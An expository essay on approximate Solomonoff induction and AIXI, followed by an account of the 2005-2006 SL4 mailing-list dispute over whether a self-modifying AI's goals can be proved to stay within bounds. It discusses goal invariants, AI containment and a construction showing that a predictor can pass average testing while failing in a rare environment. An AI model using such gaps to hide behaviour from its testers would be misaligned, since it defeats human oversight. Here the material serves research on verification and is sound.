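# Approximate Bayesian induction with Occam priors in AI design: what survives limited computing, and what can be certified

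## Ideal induction and the limits of real machines

Induction is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not, such as from past sunrises to tomorrow's or from a patient's symptoms to the disease. In Bayesian induction, a reasoner gives each of a set of hypotheses a starting probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. An Occam prior gives simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities. It is named after William of Ockham, a medieval friar who argued against including anything in an explanation that the observations do not require. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff combined Bayesian induction with an Occam prior, using every computer program as a hypothesis. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added decision-making to Solomonoff's predictor to get AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to do well in any computable environment.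 There are strong theorems about both the predictor and AIXI, but no computer can run either.

Engineers can build only approximations of the ideal reasoner, and every approximation loses something. This matters for AI safety because a theorem about the ideal reasoner is of little use to someone deciding whether to switch on a real one, unless the theorem or a weaker version of it also holds for the real one. We need to describe the ideal first so that we can measure the losses against it.

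### Four 1s in a row

Suppose a machine prints binary digits, and a reasoner considers only two hypotheses: the machine always prints 1, or it tosses a fair coin for each digit. In some fixed language for writing hypotheses, "always 1" has a description length of 2 bits and "fair coin" has a description length of 3. The Occam prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length, so "always 1" gets 0.25 and "fair coin" gets 0.125. The hypotheses with nonzero weight form the hypothesis class, which here has two members.

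The machine prints 1111. Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each hypothesis $h$ after data $D$:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(D\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$, and $P(D\mid h)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis $h'$ in the class and makes the new weights, called the posterior, add up to one.

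| Hypothesis | Description length | Prior weight | Probability of 1111 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 97.0% |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1/16 | 0.0078 | 3.0% |

The reasoner predicts the next digit by averaging the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than using only the more probable hypothesis. This average is called the Bayesian mixture. "Always 1" assigns probability 1 to the next digit being 1, and "fair coin" assigns one half, so the mixture assigns 0.970 + 0.015, or about 98.5%.

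*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) works a similar case with equal prior weights for a double-headed, a double-tailed and a fair coin. After four heads, the double-headed coin has a posterior probability of 16/17, about 94%. In the toy example, the Occam prior raises this to 32/33 because the fair coin takes one more bit to describe, which halves its weight. One more 1 in the data would have had the same effect. Description length and evidence can both be measured in bits and traded off against each other, and most of the theory follows from that.

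Bayes' rule does not supply the hypotheses or their prior weights. Legg illustrates the difficulty with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The odd numbers fit and give 9 as the next term, but the formula 2n−1+(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits just as well and gives 33. Updating on those four numbers cannot favour either hypothesis, so the preference must come from the prior, and almost everyone's prior favours 9.

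### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's answer was to admit every program as a hypothesis and to let program length set the weight. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right program. Feed it random bits as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

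Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ starts with $x$ and may continue in any way. The factor $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability of generating $p$ by coin flips. In Legg's illustration, a C program that prints 1s forever fits on one short line, while a program that prints the digits of π must be at least ten times as long, so the string of 1s gets a much larger prior weight.

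Prediction then works as in the toy example. After the digits $x$, the probability that a 1 comes next is $M(x1)$ divided by $M(x0)+M(x1)$. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) uses this form. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sums, and the shorter a remaining program is, the more weight it has in the prediction.

There is a second way to write the prior, and the proofs are easier with it. Instead of summing over programs that print a definite string, sum over probability distributions:

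$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Each $\nu$ is a distribution that some program can at least approximate from below, so the class includes noisy processes as well as deterministic ones. The probability that $\nu$ gives to data beginning with $x$ is $\nu(x)$, and its description length $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The two versions differ by at most a constant factor. Description lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and a bad enough choice makes the guarantees below arbitrarily weak, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes.

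### What the mixture guarantees

The central fact about mixtures takes one line to prove. The sum for $\xi(x)$ has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any single term in it. For any hypothesis $\mu$ in the class,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property, called dominance, means that the mixture always gives data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives them. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, it is trivial to see and crucial to the convergence results.

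To get from dominance to a statement about prediction, one needs a way to score predictions. Log loss is the usual one. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to what then happened, it pays $-\log_2 p$ bits. Certainty that turns out right costs nothing, a coin-toss guess costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 for the actual outcome costs 10. Because the probabilities of successive digits multiply, their log losses add, and the total over a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

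$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

However long the sequence runs, the total log loss of the mixture exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most the description length of $\mu$, which is the number of bits needed to write $\mu$ down. If $\mu$ is the process that produces the data, this excess is the extra loss from not knowing $\mu$ in advance.

The toy example fits this exactly. With the raw weights 0.25 and 0.125, the mixture gives 1111 a probability of 0.2578, for a log loss of 1.96 bits. "Always 1" has a loss of zero and a description length of 2 bits. As more 1s arrive, the mixture's excess loss approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it. If the data had been 0110 instead, the first digit would have ruled out "always 1". The mixture's loss would have been 7 bits, compared with 4 for "fair coin", an excess of exactly 3 bits.

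That derivation did not assume that $\mu$ was true or that the data were random. The bound compares the mixture with each hypothesis in the class on each possible sequence. So even under misspecification, when the true process lies outside the class, the mixture still does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, though that hypothesis may itself do poorly.

Solomonoff's own theorem, from 1978, does assume that the truth is in the class. It concerns the gap between the probability that the mixture gives to the next digit and the probability that the true process $\mu$ gives to it. Let $S_t$ be the expected square of that gap at step $t$, averaged over data that $\mu$ produces. Then, for binary digits,

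$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}S_t\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The key step, which Legg sets out, is that the sum of squared gaps is at most half the expected excess log loss, measured with natural logarithms. Dominance then caps the excess at $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The sum is therefore finite, so its terms shrink to zero and the predictions converge on the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. In the toy example with "always 1" as the truth, the sum is about 0.04 against a cap of 0.69, so the bound can be quite loose.

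For a truth that takes 100 bits to describe, the cap is about 35, so over an infinite future the prediction will be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 steps in expectation. The theorem doesn't specify when those steps come. They could fall in the first hour or in the tenth year, and they could be the steps that matter most to the user.

The bound also weakens when only part of the sequence has a pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits can be anything. The predictor still learns the repeated bits in the limit, but the bound on the summed squared errors is exponential in the program length of the pattern instead of proportional to it. They prove a polynomial bound for bits that a computable classification rule fixes, provided the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit. Real data look more like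 these partly patterned sequences than like the output of one short program, so the exponential case deserves more attention than introductions usually give it.

### AIXI, and why acting is harder than predicting

A predictor watches. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next. AIXI handles this by using the same mixture over programs to forecast the results of each possible course of action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

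$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds the Occam weights of all programs that return exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$ when the universal computer $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$ of the agent's life. Each remaining sum averages over the observations and rewards the agent might receive at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at that step. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg max" at the front gives the agent's choice, the action for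 which the rest of the expression is largest.

Dominance still holds for the mixture inside AIXI, but the guarantees for AIXI's behaviour are much weaker, for a reason unrelated to computing power. Legg describes an environment with two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, with no way back. AIXI has to guess, as would any other agent without inside information. He also describes a room with $N$ buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, specifying the right one takes 10 bits. A predictor that is shown the right answer after each attempt would lose about 10 bits in total, but an agent that has to find the button by pressing will make around 500 wrong presses on average. The agent's loss therefore scales with 2 to the power of the description length, rather than with the description length itself, and no agent can avoid this by being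 more intelligent.

AIXI is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Legg concedes that this could be true even if all general agents did badly. A stronger result covers a version of AIXI that mixes over a restricted class of environments. If any agent, or sequence of agents, eventually does as well as possible throughout the class, then this version does too, but the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes. For AIXI itself, even long-run success depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that under some priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

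### Why no computer can run them

Computing $M(x)$ exactly requires knowing every program whose output begins with $x$. Some programs print $x$ only after an enormous running time, and others print part of it and then loop forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and for the same reason, none can compute $M(x)$ exactly.

One can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total when it produces output beginning with $x$. The total never falls, and it tends to $M(x)$, but the person running this never knows how much is still missing. The forecast is even less reliable than the total because it is a ratio of such totals, and a short program that finishes late may push the ratio up or down by a lot.

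*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes this exact. It calls a quantity limit-computable if some program produces a stream of guesses that converges on it. The program can be stopped at any time, and its latest guess will be close to the true value if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable. The paper shows that AIXI by default is not, contrary to Hutter's 2012 claim. One obstacle is that when two actions have equal value, either will do, but no stream of approximations can confirm that the values are equal. The other is how the standard definition treats an infinite future. Leike and Hutter get around both by redefining the value of a policy and accepting an agent within a small margin of the best. That agent is limit-computable, but this does not guarantee a good answer by a given deadline.

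### Bounded rationality

Economists had faced a version of this problem earlier. The standard economic agent of the 1950s knew its options, foresaw their consequences and chose the best. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist who also helped to found AI research, objected that people have neither the information nor the computing capacity for this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he proposed an agent that sets a level that would be good enough, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that reaches the level. If the search takes too long, the agent lowers the level. Simon later called this satisficing, and the wider programme became known as bounded rationality. He faulted the theory rather than people's rationality, because a theory of rational choice that ignores the effort of choosing does not describe real people.

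An agent that would be right given unlimited time differs from one that makes the best use of the time it has. Chess is an example. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a teaching dialogue, recalls that Claude Shannon gave a formula for perfect chess in 1950, which was to search the entire tree of moves and replies. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it relied on new ideas about which moves to ignore and how to judge a position without playing it out, rather than on running Shannon's formula on faster hardware. The dialogue defends the unbounded solution as a way to make clear what the problem is, but grants that Solomonoff's theory supplies no firm recipe for approximating the ideal on a real machine.

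An agent that would match the ideal in the limit can do worse under a deadline than a much cruder one. Suppose two programs have one second to forecast the next digit of a sequence. The first starts to work through all programs in order of length and would, with unlimited time, forecast as well as the ideal, but it produces no forecast before the deadline. The other checks only whether the digits repeat with a period of ten or less, and answers at once. It wins whenever the digits do repeat this way, but may be useless on other data. The best use of the time therefore depends on the machine, the deadline and the kind of data, and the theory of bounded optimality later built this dependence into its theorems.

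### Four different shortages

A real reasoner can run short of at least four things, and having more of one does not make up for a lack of another. People often attribute all of its shortcomings to a lack of computing power, which is only one of the four.

The obvious limit is time. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary strings of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text. A computer that listed a billion billion of these strings every second would need some 80,000 years, even without running any of them as programs.

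The toy reasoner can forget nearly everything it has seen, because its posterior depends only on how many digits have appeared and whether any was a 0. When the class contains all programs, no such summary exists, because for any detail of the past, some program's next prediction depends on it. According to the Arbital dialogue, an unbounded Bayesian never expects to do worse by taking in another piece of evidence, but a reasoner may do better by forgetting solely because its computing power is limited.

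Even an infinitely fast machine could have too little data. After seeing 1111, the toy reasoner gives the fair coin a probability of 3%, and more computation on the same four digits will not change that. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the effect of the prior fades in the long run but can be large in the short run, and most applications are short-run.

The choice of hypothesis class causes the most persistent problem. Suppose the machine prints 010101 forever. The toy reasoner rules out "always 1" at the first digit and is then certain of the fair coin from that point on. It loses about a thousand bits over a thousand digits, even though the pattern is simple. More time, memory or data would not help, because its hypothesis class doesn't include the alternating pattern. Solomonoff's class avoids this problem for every computable process, which is the main reason it is so large. Any class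 small enough to average over gives up some of that protection. Rathmanner and Hutter advise using the smallest class that contains the truth, which is sound advice if one knows what the truth might be.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a small shortfall from the ideal does little harm on average but can do much more in the worst case. If a predictor's expected log loss is within η bits of the mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is of order η. For a single environment with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be of order η/$w$, and they show that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

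Li and Teng's construction takes the mixture's predictor and spoils its predictions after an unlikely opening string. Suppose the mixture gives that string a probability of one in a million, and the next thousand predictions are replaced with 50/50 predictions. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the expected log loss, because the string is so rare. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with that string, the squared error grows by about 500. A tester who samples typical environments would have almost no chance of noticing the defect beforehand. This is a worst case by design, and Li and Teng do not claim that real training produces such predictors. But it shows that a good average score cannot, by itself, certify behaviour in a rare situation.

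Judging an approximation of the ideal therefore takes more than a test score. We also need to know what it reduces (running time, memory, data, the hypothesis class, or the exactness of the averaging), which guarantee still holds, and whether it holds for every sequence, on average, or only in a limit that no one will reach. Finally, we need to ask how much we can know about the system's behavior before running it on a hard task.

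## The dispute of 2005 and 2006 over verifying a Friendly AI

In 2005 and 2006 a small group of people on SL4, a public mailing list about advanced technology and its risks, argued over how much anyone could know about a powerful AI before switching it on. Much of the argument concerned the plans of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for an AI whose goals are good for people and reliably stay that way. He wanted a proof that its goals would stay good before anyone built one.

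The case for a proof rests mainly on self-modification. Suppose each time an AI rewrites its own code, there is an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The original goals then have about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. A tester would need about three million trials without a corruption to be fairly confident that the rate was as low as one in a million. A proof that no rewrite can corrupt the goals would remove the problem, if someone could find one.

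The posts are informal and often bad-tempered, and they contain few definitions. None of the participants had a finished design to defend, so they argued about what kind of design could exist.

### Bounds on goals

Michael Wilson gave the clearest statement of what the proof should cover. He wrote partly on the institute's behalf and was working on designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks that people can. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) asked only that an AGI's goals stay within a fixed region. He didn't ask to predict what it would think or do, and he agreed that predicting much more than its goals would be impossible. The AGI could constantly surprise its makers as long as its goals stayed inside the region, much as a chess champion's moves surprise a novice who knows who will win.

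Wilson gave no formula, but the requirement fits on one line. Let $s$ be the AGI's complete internal state, $e$ any input, $q(s,e)$ the state that follows, $g(s)$ the goal that the AGI pursues in state $s$, and $B$ the set of acceptable goals. If the AGI starts with a goal in $B$, it is enough to prove that

$$g(s)\in B\;\Longrightarrow\;g(q(s,e))\in B\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } e$$

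If the goal is acceptable at one step, it is then guaranteed to be acceptable at the next, and so at every later step. The proof covers all possible inputs, so no one has to predict which ones will arrive. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant and have proved many invariants of ordinary software.

The difficulty is in defining $g$, because somebody has to be able to read the goal off the AGI's internal state. This is easy if the goal is stored in one place in memory and the AGI consults it for every decision. If the AGI's aims depend on millions of learned connections, nobody may know how to define $g$, let alone prove anything about it.

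That probably explains why Wilson was so particular about architecture. He held that the known approaches to strong verification require a system that is "Bayesian from the ground up" and "causally clean". He didn't define "causally clean" in the post, but judging from his account of how the system's parts should fit together, it seems to mean that they affect one another only in ways the designer has allowed. He didn't insist that the system choose actions by expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

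Wilson also distinguished probabilistic logic from what he called probabilistic methods. Probabilistic logic is reasoning with degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Probabilistic methods are problem-solving techniques that don't reliably obey constraints or don't reliably reach a minimum standard. One of his examples was genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions by variation and selection. He compared the distinction to the one between hard and soft real-time computing. An airbag controller is a hard real-time system because it has to trigger the airbag within milliseconds every time, while a video player is a soft one because it can drop an occasional frame.

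The distinction is useful, but "probabilistic" is a poor label for it, because a method that makes random choices can still have a firm bound on its error. In the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which makes such choices, each round wrongly passes a composite number with a probability of at most one quarter. After 20 rounds the chance of error is below one in a trillion, whatever the number. A fixed rule of thumb with no randomness may have no such bound. Verification depends on whether anyone has proved a bound that holds for every input.

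Wilson's boldest claim was that any set of rational components in a rational framework gives a system that is still rational. He added that he meant something specific by "rational" but lacked the space to describe it, so nobody can check the claim as it stands.

He thought verification was probably possible for an AGI with unbounded computing power, and said the critical question was whether a tractable design existed, meaning one that a real machine could run. He had come to believe that genetic algorithms, neural networks that change their own wiring, and the other powerful techniques of the day had acceptable replacements, but he offered this only as a personal opinion. If verification turned out to be impossible, he would accept going ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, or perhaps enhancing human intelligence first.

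Even a complete proof would not show whether the goals in $B$ are good. Wilson called this the question of Friendliness content and distinguished it from structural verification, which checks only whether goals stay within their bounds. An AGI could pass structural verification and still be reliably terrible. Wilson supported Yudkowsky's work on structure but described himself as "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about content.

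### Loosemore's objection

Thirteen days before Wilson's post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had attacked the whole approach in a reply to Yudkowsky. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, began with systems made of many simple, similar parts that compute, exchange messages and adapt. He wrote that most of these systems behave chaotically and some freeze soon after starting. A few show orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules the parts follow. He called these Complex Systems, with capitals to distinguish them from merely complicated things.

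Loosemore's example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders" that move across the grid, "guns" that emit gliders, and many other regular forms. Loosemore asked for a function that takes the rules as input and outputs all the regular forms, and claimed that no such function exists.

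He thought the same would hold for an AGI made of Bayesian parts. Designers choose Bayesian rules for the parts because they want Bayesian reasoning from the whole, but in his experience the behaviour of the whole seldom resembles the rules of the parts. In his view, designers can't know how the system will behave until a complete version has developed in a real environment. It might work well for a while on the knowledge its programmers gave it and then gradually stop working. He concluded that if AGIs that work are Complex Systems, an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is impossible. He allowed that there might be other indications of Friendliness, short of a guarantee.

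He was right that a system made of Bayesian parts need not be Bayesian as a whole. Suppose two modules each start at 50/50 on whether a door is open, and both receive the same camera image, which is four times as likely if the door is open as if it is closed. The correct posterior is 80%. Each module then sends the other its odds of 4 to 1, and each treats the message as a new observation. Both move to 16 to 1, or 94%. If they exchange their new odds, they reach 256 to 1 and are almost certain the door is open. Each module has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but has counted the same ambiguous image several times by treating the other's messages as independent evidence.

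A designer can prevent this by making every message carry a record of the observations behind it, so that no module counts the same image twice. That restricts how the parts interact, which Wilson said a verifiable design must do. But in a large system that reasons about everything it sees, keeping these records may take more computing resources than any machine has. Loosemore's first step is therefore a valid warning about carelessly assembled systems. Whether it applies to all systems depends on how many resources the records require, and neither man had figures for that.

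Even a badly overconfident AGI might keep its goals. The two modules above could hold absurd beliefs about the door for years while the system's goal stayed the same. So failing to be Bayesian overall doesn't by itself break the invariant. It would defeat the approaches Wilson knew of, because they relied on a Bayesian design, but other approaches might not need one.

### What follows from "cannot be derived"

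The case against general prediction in the Game of Life is even stronger than Loosemore made it. People have built a general-purpose computer out of Life patterns, so by Turing's result, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Yet some facts about Life hold for every pattern and are easy to prove. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive, so activity can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. A pattern that fits in a box $n$ cells wide will therefore fit in a box $n+2t$ cells wide after $t$ steps, even if no algorithm can decide the pattern's fate. The proof has the same step-by-step form as the goal invariant, since it shows that if the bound holds at one step, it also holds at the next. One can therefore sometimes prove that a system will never do certain things, even without a formula that predicts its behaviour.

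A designer also gets to choose the pattern. Four live cells in a square never change, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside them has more than two. A designer who needs a stable object can use this one and ignore the undecidable cases. Likewise, the theorems that limit program verification rule out a method that works on every program. The institute needed only one program and was free to pick an unusually transparent one. In a paper on AI control, Yampolskiy reproduces a passage making the point that a claim of impossibility has to cover every approach anyone will ever think of.

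The speed limit in Life refutes the inference from "no derivation" to "no guarantee", but it doesn't show that a useful bound on an AGI's goals exists, which Wilson would still have to prove. The speed limit is easy to prove partly because it rules out so little, and a bound on goals would have to be strong enough to keep people safe.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, drew a similar inference from a different theorem. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, took up the institute's plan to prove that an AI's primary goal would not change as the AI evolved, and noted that it had published no details of the plan. He objected that any such proof must take place within a formal system, and that by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a consistent system leaves some true statements unprovable. He added Roger Penrose's argument that a machine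 based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than people, which most logicians reject. Gödel's theorem does not imply that the statement about the AI's goals is one of the unprovable ones. There is a narrower worry that Hibbard didn't raise. A consistent system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, which makes trouble for an AI that has to prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy. (Shane Legg argued in 2006, on other grounds, that Friendliness is unprovable.)

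The remaining step in Loosemore's argument was that a working AGI would be a Complex System. In a second post, Loosemore supported this by arguing that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and had never seen one with Bayesian behaviour at both the local and the global level. Loosemore wrote that such a system would be "an utter freak", and argued that Occam's razor therefore counted against it.

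The record is weaker evidence than he supposed, because people who study complex systems pick systems that surprise them. Engineers routinely build systems that behave predictably, such as a tree of adding circuits, which also adds. Adaptation is not always an obstacle either. If a third Bayesian reasoner uses Bayes' rule to weigh the forecasts of two others with separate hypothesis classes, the result is exactly one Bayesian reasoner over both classes, so the whole learns in the same way as its parts.

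In response to such examples, Loosemore granted that the Bayesian core might be perfectly predictable. But he said this would mean nothing until someone described the rest of a working system, which has to form its own concepts and connect its symbols to things in the world. He thought the complexity would arise there.

This is the best point in his posts, and it applies directly to $g$. Suppose the goal in an AGI's memory reads "keep people healthy", and its designers have proved that no process can alter those words. The AGI will still revise what it counts as a person and as health as it learns, so what it pursues can change even if the words don't. A defender of verification can reply that $g$ should stand for the goal as the AGI interprets it, but then the proof has to cover the learning as well, and in 2005 nobody had such a proof or a clear idea of what it would look like.

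Loosemore later softened his claim of impossibility to a prediction about engineering. When he reissued the argument the following summer in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore 2006), he added a postscript denying that he had shown that a Bayesian AGI must be complex. He claimed only "overwhelming indications" that it would be, and said that the opposite result would be extraordinarily interesting.

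### Bayes as a measure and as a mechanism

Loosemore also accused Bayesians of mistaking a formalism that roughly describes intelligence for the mechanism that produces it. He compared them to the followers of Ptolemy, who explained the planets' motions with epicycles, circles riding on other circles, and added more whenever the data did not fit.

In the message Loosemore was answering, Yudkowsky had denied that he took Bayes for the mechanism. He wrote that Bayesian inference and expected utility are ways to measure the power of an intelligence. He compared them to a theory of aerodynamic lift, which helps people who want to build an aeroplane but doesn't tell them how. He also offered a bet. If Loosemore named three subtleties of real intelligence that standard Bayesian theory seemed to miss, Yudkowsky would describe how AIXI could handle them, given infinite computing power.

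Loosemore replied that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have offered the same bet with an infinite number of epicycles. He is right about the mathematics, since enough circles can match any smooth closed path as closely as one likes. Fitting the real orbits is therefore no evidence for the scheme, because it could fit any orbit.

Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. He asked Loosemore to imagine that planets move in ellipses but that ellipses take too much computation to use. Astronomers would then have to work with epicycles, and they would do so better if they remembered what they were approximating. Yudkowsky compared Bayesian probability to the ellipse and practical algorithms to the epicycles, whereas Loosemore thought Bayesian probability was the epicycle. They were answering different questions, since Yudkowsky was describing what good reasoning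 is and Loosemore was describing what one would find inside a machine that reasons well.

Nobody took the bet. Loosemore wrote the next day that he had never claimed there were situations an infinitely large Bayesian computer couldn't handle. His complaint was that the defence needed the infinite computer. That seems fair. Even with unlimited computing, AIXI is weaker evidence than the bet implies. It can choose the wrong one of two options it has no way to tell apart, and under some priors it never learns to act optimally. It also doesn't model a stable goal, because its reward comes from outside and the theory gives it no way to rewrite itself.

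The reply about measurement does answer Loosemore's charge of confusing a description with a mechanism, because anyone can score a forecaster by log loss without knowing how it works. But a score comes after the forecast, and the institute wanted assurance beforehand. Wilson's plan needed probability theory in the machinery itself, where it could be used in a proof. If probability theory is used only to score forecasts, Loosemore's accusation fails, but the verification plan has no basis. Yudkowsky clearly wanted more than that. He told Loosemore that because his concern was Friendly AI, he had given up blind exploration and would understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

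The same disagreement came up again in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), between Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had also taken part in the SL4 debate. Goertzel criticized Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on rational belief. One requirement is that different routes to the same conclusion must give it the same degree of belief. Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet it. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody has unlimited computing power but held that finite reasoners can approximate the ideal. He said that if he had to program an AI to learn about the world, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory.

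Muehlhauser's answer is a reasonable recipe for good forecasts but an incomplete basis for proof, because theorems about the ideal don't automatically hold for an approximation. For example, Li and Teng's spoiled predictor is nearly perfect on average but useless in one rare environment. A proof about a real AGI therefore also has to cover the AGI's errors.

### Goertzel and the world outside the computer

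Wilson had been answering Goertzel on SL4. In the message Wilson quotes, Goertzel defined an emergent behaviour as one that people could in principle predict from a system's parts but that is extremely hard to compute in practice. This is milder than Loosemore's version, in which prediction is impossible, but it is still a problem for safety, because if running the system is the only practical way to find out what it will do, its makers find out too late.

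Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AGI risk (*Corrigendum*) lists among its sources a 2006 essay by Goertzel on the apparent limits of "AI Friendliness" and similar ideas. The essay's title attributes these limits to "the Complexity of the World", and Goertzel later made an argument of that kind with Joel Pitt. Their *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) gives three obstacles to a proof of Friendliness. The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, but philosophers have struggled for centuries to formalise morality. If it depended on the physical environment, it would need a formal description of that environment, though physics still lacks a complete and consistent theory.

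Yudkowsky had by then explained that he wanted a proof only about what happens inside the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU", the computer's processor. The proof would establish that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this whole property, including the clause about preserving it, whenever it modifies itself. It would not establish that the outcome in the physical universe will be good. Goertzel's *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) includes this explanation, which Yudkowsky gave to correct Goertzel's poor first summary of the idea.

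Goertzel called the first property internal Friendliness and the second physical Friendliness. A pair of equations from his post makes the difference precise:

$$S_{t+1}=q(S_t,E_t)\qquad\qquad E_{t+1}=r(S_t,E_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the AI at time $t$ and $E_t$ is the state of its environment. An internal proof concerns $q$, the AI's own program, and can treat the environment as a source of arbitrary inputs. A physical proof also needs $r$, which stands for the laws of physics and everything else that affects how the world responds. Goertzel and Pitt's third obstacle therefore blocks a physical proof but not an internal one. Their second obstacle affects the internal proof less than it seems to, because one can study how any goal survives self-modification before choosing which one to install.

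Another reason for their doubt was that nobody could be strongly certain of the future behaviour of beings far more intelligent than people. Wilson had said in 2005 that he didn't need such certainty. Predictability and safety are still linked. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Wilson could have accepted the conclusion about predictability and still looked for a proof of adherence.

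Goertzel was right, though, to argue that an internal proof is worth less than the name suggests. He imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. In that scenario, an internally Friendly AI would cause a catastrophe through no fault of its own. He also observed that a physicist of the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the laws of physics as then understood.

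A less exotic problem comes from the words "given its beliefs". An AI that sincerely tries to cure patients but is wrong about a drug will poison them while still satisfying Yudkowsky's property. The proof would cover the AI's goals but not its beliefs, which would depend on how well it performs induction. Solomonoff's theorem shows that the total error of induction is finite, but only for an ideal reasoner that no one can build, and it does not establish when the errors will occur. The proof also assumes that the processor works as specified, so it would not cover a hardware fault or an intruder who rewrites the memory.

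Oddly, Goertzel came to think that the internal proof might be within reach. His GOLEM design, which he first called the "Chinese Parent" architecture, keeps a few parts of the AI fixed and lets everything else change:

- A goal evaluator, separate from the rest of the system, rates how well each possible future would fulfil the goal.
- A predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each of those futures.
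- A searcher looks for better programs, including better predictors and better searchers.
- A tester checks each candidate predictor against the record of the past.
- A fixed metaprogram then runs whichever program has the best expected result.

Goertzel conjectured that if the goal includes keeping this arrangement intact, one can very likely prove that the AI will maintain it, provided that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He didn't prove this, and nine days later he described the theorems he had sketched as "pretty weak". He thought the hard problem was the goal evaluator, which would have to adapt the goals to a changing world without losing their spirit.

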